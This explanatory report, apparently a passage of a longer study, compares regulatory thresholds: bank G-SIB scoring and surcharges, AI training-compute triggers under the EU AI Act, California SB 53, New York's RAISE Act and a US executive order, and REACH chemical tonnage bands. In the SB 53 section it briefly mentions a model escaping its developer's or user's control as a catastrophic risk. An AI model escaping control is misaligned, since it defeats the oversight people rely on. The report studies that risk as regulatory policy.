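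The Code of Federal Regulations' *Method 1 score* caps the substitutability group at 100 points, which limits how much one specialty can raise a bank's score. Without the cap, a bank that held 20% of the world's assets in custody would get 133 points from that indicator alone and would be a G-SIB even if it did nothing else.

The score compares a bank with its peers, so it adjusts to growth without any change in the law. Total exposures at large banks worldwide grew from $89.7 trillion in 2014 to $115.6 trillion in 2024. A bank whose exposures stayed at $1.5 trillion would have seen its size points fall from 33.5 to 25.9. A bank's score also rises if its competitors shrink.

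### From score to surcharge

Once a US bank is a G-SIB, it calculates a second score, called Method 2, and must meet the higher of the two resulting capital surcharges. Method 2 replaces the substitutability category with short-term wholesale funding. For the other categories, it multiplies a bank's amounts by fixed numbers from 2015, so the score rises as the economy grows even if the bank's share of world banking stays the same.

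The Code of Federal Regulations' *GSIB surcharge* converts the scores into a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

| Score | Surcharge under method 1 | Surcharge under method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 130 | 0% | 0% |
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Suppose the invented bank has $600 billion of risk-weighted assets and scores 250 under method 2. Its method 1 score of 144 implies a surcharge of 1%, or $6 billion, and its method 2 score implies 1.5%, or $9 billion. The larger amount applies, so the bank needs $9 billion of extra capital. If it falls short, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. An increase in the surcharge takes effect a full calendar year after the bank calculates it, while a cut takes effect the next January. By contrast, banks in the category system move up quickly and down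 slowly.

One flaw in method 2 is that a bank can lower the short-term funding part of its score by adding risk-weighted assets, without reducing its short-term funding. This part of the score is the bank's short-term wholesale funding divided by its risk-weighted assets, multiplied by 350. The invented bank, with $120 billion of such funding and $600 billion of risk-weighted assets, gets 70 points. If it adds $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and funds them with long-term debt, it gets 52.5. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed using the dollar amount of short-term funding instead.

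The proposal would also shrink the surcharge's steps from half a percentage point to a tenth. A single extra point of score can now add $3 billion to this bank's required capital, whereas each of the smaller steps would add $600 million. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, expected to complete the changes shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

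A score like this could replace the asset thresholds. The Federal Reserve asked for comment on using the score to sort all large banks into categories, and most commenters preferred the separate thresholds because they were simpler and more transparent. The bank with $180 billion in assets and $90 billion of nonbank assets can see why it is in Category III and what would move it out. Under the score, its managers would also need to know what the world's other large banks had done that year.

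### Decisions that override the number

A 2018 law raised the general asset threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve has much discretion over banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, but it must still run periodic stress tests on banks with at least $100 billion. Publicly traded banks with at least $50 billion must still have a risk committee.

The Federal Reserve may also apply any of the other stricter standards to a bank in the $100–250 billion range, or to a group of such banks. It must first find that the standard is appropriate to limit risks to the financial system or to keep the banks sound, and it must consider their size, complexity, riskiness, capital structure and financial activities. In 2019 it used this power to put every bank above $100 billion in at least Category IV.

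Several commenters argued that Congress had meant to free most of these banks from stricter standards, and that the Federal Reserve could not impose them on a bank whose only risk factor was its size. The Federal Reserve replied that the law lists size as a factor, and that it had already allowed for the lack of other risks by making Category IV the lightest category. Other commenters thought Category IV was too lenient, and one wanted to keep the old requirements until they had been in place for a full business cycle. Because the Federal Reserve set most of the Category IV requirements by regulation, it could change them the same way, without Congress having to change the threshold.

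Some large financial companies own no bank, so the asset thresholds don't apply to them. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, designate a nonbank company for Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten US financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's. In 2013 and 2014 the council designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric.

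MetLife sued over its designation as systemically important, and a federal judge overturned it in 2016. GE Capital won its release that year after selling much of its business. The Financial Stability Oversight Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. Regulators have to defend a designation, in court if necessary, because it rests on their judgement about one company. A bank can hardly contest a $250 billion asset threshold by arguing that its own business is harmless, since the threshold applies to every bank of that size.

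## How training-compute triggers work

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, often billions of them. To train it, a developer runs text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the output. This takes a huge number of multiplications and additions. Each one is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number of these operations is the model's training compute.

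Unlike a company's yearly tonnage or a bank's assets, a model's training compute never falls, so a model that has crossed a threshold can't drop back below it.

### Estimating the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, give two ways to estimate training compute. The first multiplies four numbers:

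C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips reach. U is below 1 because chips wait part of the time for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In a worked example, the Commission gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes 50% use. A run of 23.4 days lasts about 2.02 million seconds, so

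10,000 × 2,020,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 10^25.

Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as much, which means 100,000 chips for the same 23.4 days or the original 10,000 for 234 days.

The share of peak speed that the chips achieve is the hardest input to know in advance, and it can determine whether a training run crosses a threshold. If the 10,000 chips run for 30 days, they perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations at 50% of peak, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and about 9 × 10^24 at 35%, which is below it.

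The other method starts from the model. For large language models in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short chunks of text that the model reads. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and in about four more operations when the developer's software works out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. One with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens takes about 10^26.

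A developer may use any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 could therefore represent a true value from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so a model just over the threshold can have an acceptable estimate below it. The developer must document its assumptions.

### Which operations count

For the 10^25 line, the Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This is how the rule applies to an invented model:

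| Work | Operations performed (× 10^24) | Operations that count (× 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on a large body of text | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Generating private artificial training data, most of it later thrown away | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training for particular skills and behaviour) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Training a separate model that scores the main model's answers | 0.8 | 0 |
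| Safety tests | 0.3 | 0 |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | 0 |
| Total | 13.6 | 9.5 |

The developer performed 1.36 × 10^25 operations, but only 9.5 × 10^24 count, so the model is just below the threshold. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for the 90 discarded samples also counts, because it had to generate all 100 to find those ten. Failed experiments do not count because they improve the model only through what the staff learn from them.

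The computing used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if anyone can download the data, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer that merges two models or starts from an existing one adds the computing that went into them. But a developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, leaves out the computing that trained the large one, which gives developers one way to stay below the threshold.

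A chip can run faster by using shorter, less precise numbers, but each operation on them counts as much toward the trigger as a more precise one.

### The EU's two lines

The AI Act puts general-purpose models in two tiers. Its duties for both have applied since 2 August 2025, although the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the parliament's research service, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

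The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. It comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act. A model meets the criterion if its training compute exceeds this threshold and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. For this threshold, developers count only the operations that directly update the model's parameters, so compute used to generate synthetic data is excluded.

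The Commission based the number on the Act's preamble, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. It estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. One model with 600 million parameters took more operations than one with 3.8 billion because it trained on about 11 times as much text. The consultation draft had used 10^22 as an example, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explained that some of its original reference models were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it judged unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

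The criterion is only a guide. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. A model trained with less compute than the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

The European Commission says every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it needs only the copyright policy and the data summary. Using a model only within the company can also count as putting it on the market, if the company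 needs it to serve customers or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

The upper line is in the Act itself. A model belongs to the category "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then do four more things:

- test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
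- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft

The open-source exemptions no longer apply. A provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice written by independent experts, or by other means the Commission finds adequate.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

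### Two weeks' notice

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before they cross the threshold, because the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. If a provider works out on 10 January that a run planned for March will take 2 × 10^25 operations, it has until 24 January to notify, even though the model does not yet exist. In the notice, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated.

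If the estimate falls below the threshold, the developer must keep counting for as long as it develops the model, because the Commission treats all later work by the same developer as part of the same model. Suppose a developer releases a model after 8 × 10^24 operations and uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it the next year. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission even though neither stage reached the threshold alone.

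### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores, or forecast scores if it hasn't yet trained the model. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

The standard for "the most advanced models" changes over time, and the Commission says it does not mean a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations may be among the best one year and ordinary two years later, so the same evidence could fail at first and succeed later.

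If a model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because it treats safeguards as part of what the provider must do after classification. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and objecting does not suspend them. They end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the objection. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. Even so, the provider can argue against classification, an option that a US bank above an asset threshold lacks.

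### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk category even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, but it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include benchmark results and the number of users.

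The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it gives new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can use the same power against a provider that crossed 10^25 and failed to notify it. The duties then apply from the date of the crossing, and the provider also risks a fine.

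### Modifying someone else's model

Thousands of companies adapt existing models to their own purposes, and the Commission did not want to make each of them a provider. Under its guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

If a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 to adapt it, a sixth of the original amount, does not become a provider. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^25, or 40%, does. If the original model was in the systemic-risk category, as this one was, the Commission presumes that the new version is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on all the duties of that category. A company that becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

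The Commission uses a fraction because training on the same amount of extra text takes more operations in a larger model. With a fixed number of operations as the trigger, the same modification could fall below it in a small model and above it in a large one.

But many developers don't publish their training compute. If a company doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model this is about 3.3 × 10^24, so the company that used 5 × 10^24 on the model above would become a provider in that case.

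The fraction can also leave a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it with 2.5 × 10^24 more, the total is 1.15 × 10^25. The second company used less than a third as much as the first, so apparently neither has to notify the Commission, although the Commission treats the fraction as a guide and decides case by case. In 2025 it expected few modifications to reach a third at first, and more to do so as companies use more computing for them.

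### California's line at 10^26

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

*California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer (whole-number) operations count too, a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to a different kind of arithmetic. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

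A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to, and who has used or intends to use the required 10^26 operations. A company that makes small changes to another company's model therefore seems to stay outside the law, since it has not used that much computing power itself. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

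A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one. If its parent company earns another $400 million, their combined revenue of $600 million makes the start-up a large frontier developer. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under this law, although that model is at nine times the EU's upper threshold.

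Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

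A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The developer summarizes its risk assessments in the release report and normally sends the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally every three months. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalty in California as $1 million per violation.

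SB 53 has no equivalent of rebuttal, which would let a developer above the threshold argue that its model is harmless, or of designation, which would let the state cover a dangerous model below it. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### New York's version

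New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

As amended, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions, including the 10^26-operation threshold, the kinds of training that count toward it and the $500 million revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster, the earlier version identified large developers by a compute-based measure instead of revenue.

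The duties are also close to California's, but New York is stricter on several points. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Large developers also share the cost of the new office that administers the law. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

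The act exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI, whatever the size of the model. The new office can add reporting requirements by regulation and recommend changes to the act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028, but it cannot designate a model below 10^26 operations.

### A federal threshold without a number

President Trump revoked the previous administration's mandatory reporting rule in January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold. Instead, it requires several agencies to develop a classified process for testing how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model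 must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

Participation is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered, and may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only.

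Testing measures the hazard more directly than compute does, but it does not provide the early warning that a compute estimate does. The threshold also covers only cyber risk, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but expert in biological weapons.

The government has not made it easy to judge how well the process works. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was ready by its August deadline but that officials would not disclose its contents. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends publishing the capabilities that trigger a review, so that companies can predict what will happen and the public can tell whether the government acted on evidence.

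### The lines side by side

| Line | What counts | Main duties | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 FLOP | Operations that directly update the parameters | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Depends in the end on whether the model can do a wide range of tasks |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | All computing that adds to the model's capabilities, within 30% | Notice within two weeks; testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Provider may rebut; Commission may designate models below the line |
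| EU, one third of the original model's compute | Computing spent on the modification | Those of a provider, limited to the changes unless the original has systemic risk | Commission decides case by case |
| California, 10^26 operations | Original training plus later fine-tuning and other material changes | Release report; incident reports within 15 days | None |
| California, 10^26 and more than $500 million revenue | The same, plus the revenue of affiliates | Also a public risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | None |
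| New York, 10^26 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Release report; incident reports within 72 hours | Exempts academic research at accredited universities |
| New York, 10^26 and more than $500 million revenue (from January 2027) | Same as California | Also a risk framework, a disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs | Same as above |
| US executive order, no number | Results of classified cyber tests | None compulsory; optional government access for up to 30 days | The NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models are covered |

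## How well tonnage tracks chemical hazard

The harm a chemical does depends on its hazard (what it can do to a body or an ecosystem) and on exposure (how much of it gets there). Tonnage can stand in only for exposure, so a tonne of a carcinogen and a tonne of harmless filler count the same under REACH.

Exposure also depends on how people use the substance. A rough measure is

amount released = tonnes × share that escapes during use.

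Three invented substances show how much the second factor can matter:

| Use | Tonnes a year | Share that escapes | Amount released | REACH band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material in a mostly closed chemical plant | 2,000 | 0.01% | 200 kg | 1,000 tonnes or more |
| Additive in paint | 60 | 2% | 1,200 kg | 10 to under 100 |
| Ingredient of a cleaning spray | 8 | 100% | 8,000 kg | 1 to under 10 |

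The spray ingredient has the smallest volume and the fewest required tests, yet its releases are 40 times as large as the raw material's. REACH partly corrects this mismatch by requiring less data on intermediates under strict control. Widespread consumer use of the spray can at most trigger the full set of tests for the lowest tonnage band, which does not include the 28-day study.

Tonnage works better for comparing substances with the same use, since spraying 80 tonnes of an ingredient would release ten times as much as spraying 8 tonnes. It is a better guide to the total amount released than to any one person's dose. Eight tonnes is 4 grams each when spread over two million households, but 200 kilograms each when handled by 40 workers in one workshop.

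In *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals*, Botham, Cronin and colleagues (2023) consider it inevitable that many substances are tested too little or too much for the exposure they cause. They did not count these substances, because that would require studying how people use each of the thousands of registered chemicals. They recommend such a study.

### The health questions each band leaves open

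Botham and colleagues sorted the studies that REACH requires under eight health questions, then rated how well the studies required in each tonnage band answer each question. "Full" means the studies give enough information to classify the substance or set a safe exposure level. "Some" means they give enough to identify clearly harmful and clearly harmless substances but leave others undecided.

| Health question | 1–10 tonnes | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
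|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to skin or eyes | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Allergy | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Damage to genes | Some | Full | Full | Full |
| Short-term exposure | Some | Full | Full | Full |
| Exposure over months | None | Some | Full | Full |
| Exposure over many years | None | None | Some | Full |
| Cancer | Some | Some | Some | Full, if earlier results trigger a cancer study |
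| Fertility and unborn children | None | Some | Some | Full |
| Registered substances | 4,901 (39%) | 2,857 (23%) | 2,346 (19%) | 2,335 (19%) |

Only 19% of the substances are in the band where the law requires a full answer to every question. In the lowest band, the short-term test mainly records whether animals die from a single swallowed dose, so it would miss most non-fatal effects.

The ratings describe what the law demands. A dossier may contain less, or it may contain more, such as old studies that the company was not obliged to carry out. The researchers, several of whom work for chemical companies, warn against concluding that the other 81% of substances have had no proper evaluation. Their headline figure is that 62% of substances have information only on short-term exposure, allergy and gene damage. That figure includes the 10–100 tonne band, although their table lists some information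 on months of exposure and on reproduction for that band.

### Mutagens at 1 to 10 tonnes

A mutagen damages genetic material, which can lead to cancer or inherited disease. In the lowest band, REACH requires one test for mutagenicity, the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to the substance and checks them for mutations. A positive result leads to further testing. After a negative result, the law requires no more mutagenicity tests until the registrant reaches 10 tonnes.

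*Current EU regulatory requirements for the assessment of chemicals and cosmetic products* lists three kinds of genetic damage that a full assessment needs to cover: changes within genes, broken or rearranged chromosomes, and lost or extra chromosomes. No single test covers all three. The Ames test uses bacteria and detects the first kind. Bacteria do not package their DNA in chromosomes like those of humans, so a substance that breaks human chromosomes can pass.

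*How many mutagens are missed under REACH due to limited low tonnage* (2025) estimated the size of this gap. The researchers started from a list by Denmark's environmental agency of substances that computer models predict to be mutagenic. According to *Multi-Strategy Assessment of Different Uses of QSAR under REACH Analysis of Alternatives*, the agency models seven tests, including the Ames test, tests for chromosome damage in hamster cells and two tests in living mice. It lists a substance only if the models of cell tests agree with the models of animal tests. The researchers looked up the listed substances in the low-tonnage registrations. Only about a quarter had a positive Ames result, the finding that leads to follow-up under REACH.

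Some of the predictions will be wrong, so they don't show that REACH misses three quarters of mutagens. Suppose the models flag 100 substances, of which 25 have a positive Ames result and are mutagens. If 30 of the other 75 are false alarms, the Ames test has missed 45 of 70 mutagens. If 60 are false alarms, it has missed 15 of 40. The models may also overlook some mutagens, which would make the true gap larger. The gap is still hard to dismiss, because it occurs where the biology of the Ames test predicts it.

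The researchers recommend adding a cell-based micronucleus test, which looks for chromosome fragments left outside the nucleus after a cell divides. A few low-tonnage dossiers already contain an animal version, mostly with negative results. The negative results are inconclusive because the animal test examines cells that form in the bone marrow, and these dossiers do not show that the substance reached the marrow.

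### Known carcinogens below the line

The 2025 study concerns suspected mutagens. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) gives the number of substances that registrants already classify as carcinogens, mutagens or reproductive toxicants (CMR substances) in the two categories with the strongest evidence.

| Substances registered with full Annex VII data at the end of 2019 | Number | CMR | Share |
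|---|---|---|---|
| At 1–10 tonnes only | 5,744 | 85 | 1.5% |
| At 1–10 tonnes by some companies and above 10 tonnes by others or in other registrations | 3,520 | 209 | 5.9% |
| Total | 9,264 | 294 | 3.2% |

In the lowest band, 71% of the CMR substances also have a registration at a higher volume and therefore a chemical safety assessment, although that assessment may not cover every use by the smaller companies. For the other 85, REACH requires neither a chemical safety assessment nor a check on whether they are persistent, toxic and likely to build up in living things.

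In the table, known CMR substances are four times as common among substances that also have a higher registration (5.9% against 1.5%). Some of this difference must come from companies testing high-volume substances more thoroughly, and the count can't show how much. The figure of 85 is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out any CMR substances that testing has not yet identified.

Once a substance is classified as a CMR, other EU rules apply to it at any volume, even below 10 tonnes. Companies may not sell it to the public, alone or in a mixture, above set concentrations, and employers must replace it if they can or else use closed equipment. But these rules depend on the classification, which in turn depends on data. In 2018, Marjolijn Woutersen and colleagues at RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, reported that the data REACH requires were insufficient to classify a substance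 as a presumed carcinogen or mutagen, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH data insufficient to classify carcinogens and mutagens*. *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step* explains that classifying a carcinogen from animal data usually takes a standard long-term cancer study. REACH can require one only from 1,000 tonnes, and only in some cases.

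### Missing data above the line

The comparison so far assumes that a company above a line submits what the law asks for. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment tested that assumption for the highest band, substances at 1,000 tonnes or more. In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) screened 1,814 dossiers on eight topics, including mutations, repeated doses, reproduction and build-up in living things. Only one dossier passed on every topic, and 58% fell short on at least one, usually one or two. The researchers could not reach a verdict on the other 42%, often because the company had submitted data on a similar substance or a reason for skipping a test.

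That last figure sounds worse than it is, because one unresolved topic out of eight kept a dossier from passing. A count by topic is fairer. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) examined the substitute data and the reasons given for missing data in the same dossiers, and found that between 12% and 61% of the entries were inadequate, depending on the topic.

Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, then reviewed the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes, screening 2,053 dossiers and checking a random 500 of them more closely. The averages over the eight topics are:

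| Band | Adequate | Inadequate | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 45% | 24% | 31% |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | 34% | 33% | 33% |

The higher band's worse result does not show that its registrants were more careless. They had to supply more studies on reproduction and prenatal development, and their dossiers dated from 2014 or earlier. The lower band's dossiers ran to March 2017, after ECHA had published guidance on using data from similar substances. The reviewers also changed their method. In the first review, they failed any entry whose test material did not match the registered substance, unless the company had labelled it as a comparison. In the later one, they first checked whether the company had justified the difference.

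Only 12% of the entries in the 100–1,000 tonne band relied on a standard test of the registered substance. More than half relied on substitute data or a reason for not testing. Some of these reasons were plainly wrong. Companies often justified skipping the 90-day study by arguing that the 28-day study had found no harm. The law accepts that only if the substance is also unreactive, insoluble, impossible to inhale and not absorbed by the body, and human exposure is limited. Of the 35 entries that used the special exemptions for the 90-day study, 21 did not address every condition.

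The reviewers checked whether the paperwork for substitute data met the formal rules, but did not examine the science in depth, so some entries that passed may be unsound and some that failed may need only a better explanation. They stress that their method differs from ECHA's official checks. But ECHA, in a presentation on those checks, also reported gaps in most of the dossiers it examined. Checks do work on the dossiers that receive them, since 1,235 of the 1,442 evaluations ECHA had concluded ended with compliant information.

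Problems with chemical registration data persist. According to the EU platform Transition Pathways, ECHA's latest five-year report found that dossiers have improved but many substances still await full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that the agency still considers data quality and late updates a problem. In Great Britain, transitional rules postponed the registration deadlines, and according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*, most dossiers submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data.

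Springer and colleagues found that the environmental exposure estimates required by law were also missing from 266 high-tonnage dossiers. Those estimates are supposed to show how much of a substance escapes into the environment, so that REACH no longer has to rely on tonnage.

Outsiders can do little to find such gaps. Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues (2016), in *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH*, examined the public entries on the effects of repeated doses for 60 substances. They could not identify the source of 63% of the 523 citations, mostly because the source was an unpublished company report.

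### PFAS and the problem of persistence

Annual tonnage measures how much of a substance enters the market each year. It is a fair guide to how much is in the environment at any time if the substance breaks down quickly, but a poorer one if the substance persists, because releases from earlier years are still there.

Suppose companies release the same amount E every year, and half of whatever is in the environment breaks down in each period h, measured in years. The amount in the environment then levels off at about

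1.44 × E × h.

If a substance with a half-life of ten days is released at a steady 500 tonnes a year, the amount in the environment levels off at about 20 tonnes. A substance that never breaks down reaches 20 tonnes after four years of releases at only 5 tonnes a year, and 200 tonnes after 40 years. If both releases stop, less than 1% of the first substance is left after ten weeks, while all of the second remains. REACH would put the first substance in the 100–1,000 tonne band and the second in the lowest band.

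PFAS are the best-known persistent chemicals. Manufacturers use this family of synthetic chemicals in products such as waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that PFAS, or the smaller PFAS they turn into, can last in the environment for a very long time. A low tonnage this year therefore gives little reassurance about exposure in 30 years.

The biodegradability test in the lowest tonnage band gives only a rough indication of how long a substance persists. The test usually runs for 28 days, and a substance that fails it might persist for months or for centuries.

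Counting each substance separately also works poorly for PFAS. A hypothetical company that uses 12 similar PFAS at 900 kilograms each could release up to 10.8 tonnes a year without registering any of them. If regulators restrict one, the company can switch to another. RIVM's *REACH jaarverslag 2022* (2023) describes a proposal to avoid this with a single European ban on the use of about 10,000 PFAS. RIVM drew up the proposal with authorities in Germany, Sweden, Norway and Denmark after concluding that making and using any PFAS in the group leads to an unacceptable risk. It also reports that the EU has identified one PFAS, PFHpA, as a substance of very high concern. PFHpA is a breakdown product, so it can appear in the environment where nobody has made or imported it.

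PFAS are only a partial argument against a low-volume exemption, because manufacturers make some of them in large volumes, including many thousands of tonnes of the plastic that coats non-stick pans. REACH exempts that plastic from registration because it is a polymer, so a lower tonnage threshold would not have changed that.

### Money, animals and priorities

The main argument for using tonnage is that regulators cannot test every substance at once. Companies around the world produce about 100,000 substances, according to *Towards non-animal testing in European regulatory toxicology* (2025). Regulators have to decide which to test first, and companies already have volume figures.

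Because the cost of a study is fixed, it also adds the most per tonne to low-volume products. Some companies would stop selling such a substance if they had to pay for more tests, and their customers might switch to one that nobody has tested either.

A 28-day study also uses animals, at least 40 in the standard international design (ten at each of three doses and ten untreated). Testing all 4,901 substances in the lowest band this way would take about 196,000 animals, or fewer if companies already had suitable data. Botham and colleagues add that large parts of the population are unlikely to take in much of a low-volume chemical over a long period. The expected benefit per animal is therefore smaller than at high volumes, though this argument is weaker for chemicals used in workshops or consumer sprays and for persistent ones.

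This is a good reason to require expensive animal studies only at higher volumes, but a much weaker reason to skip cheap tests at lower ones. The micronucleus test in cells needs no live animals, and Botham and colleagues suggest using cell tests and computer models to sort low-tonnage substances into those of higher and lower concern. These methods can't yet replace animal studies, especially for effects on reproduction and from years of exposure, where many biological processes can go wrong. But the lowest tonnage band doesn't require those studies, so the methods would add information there.

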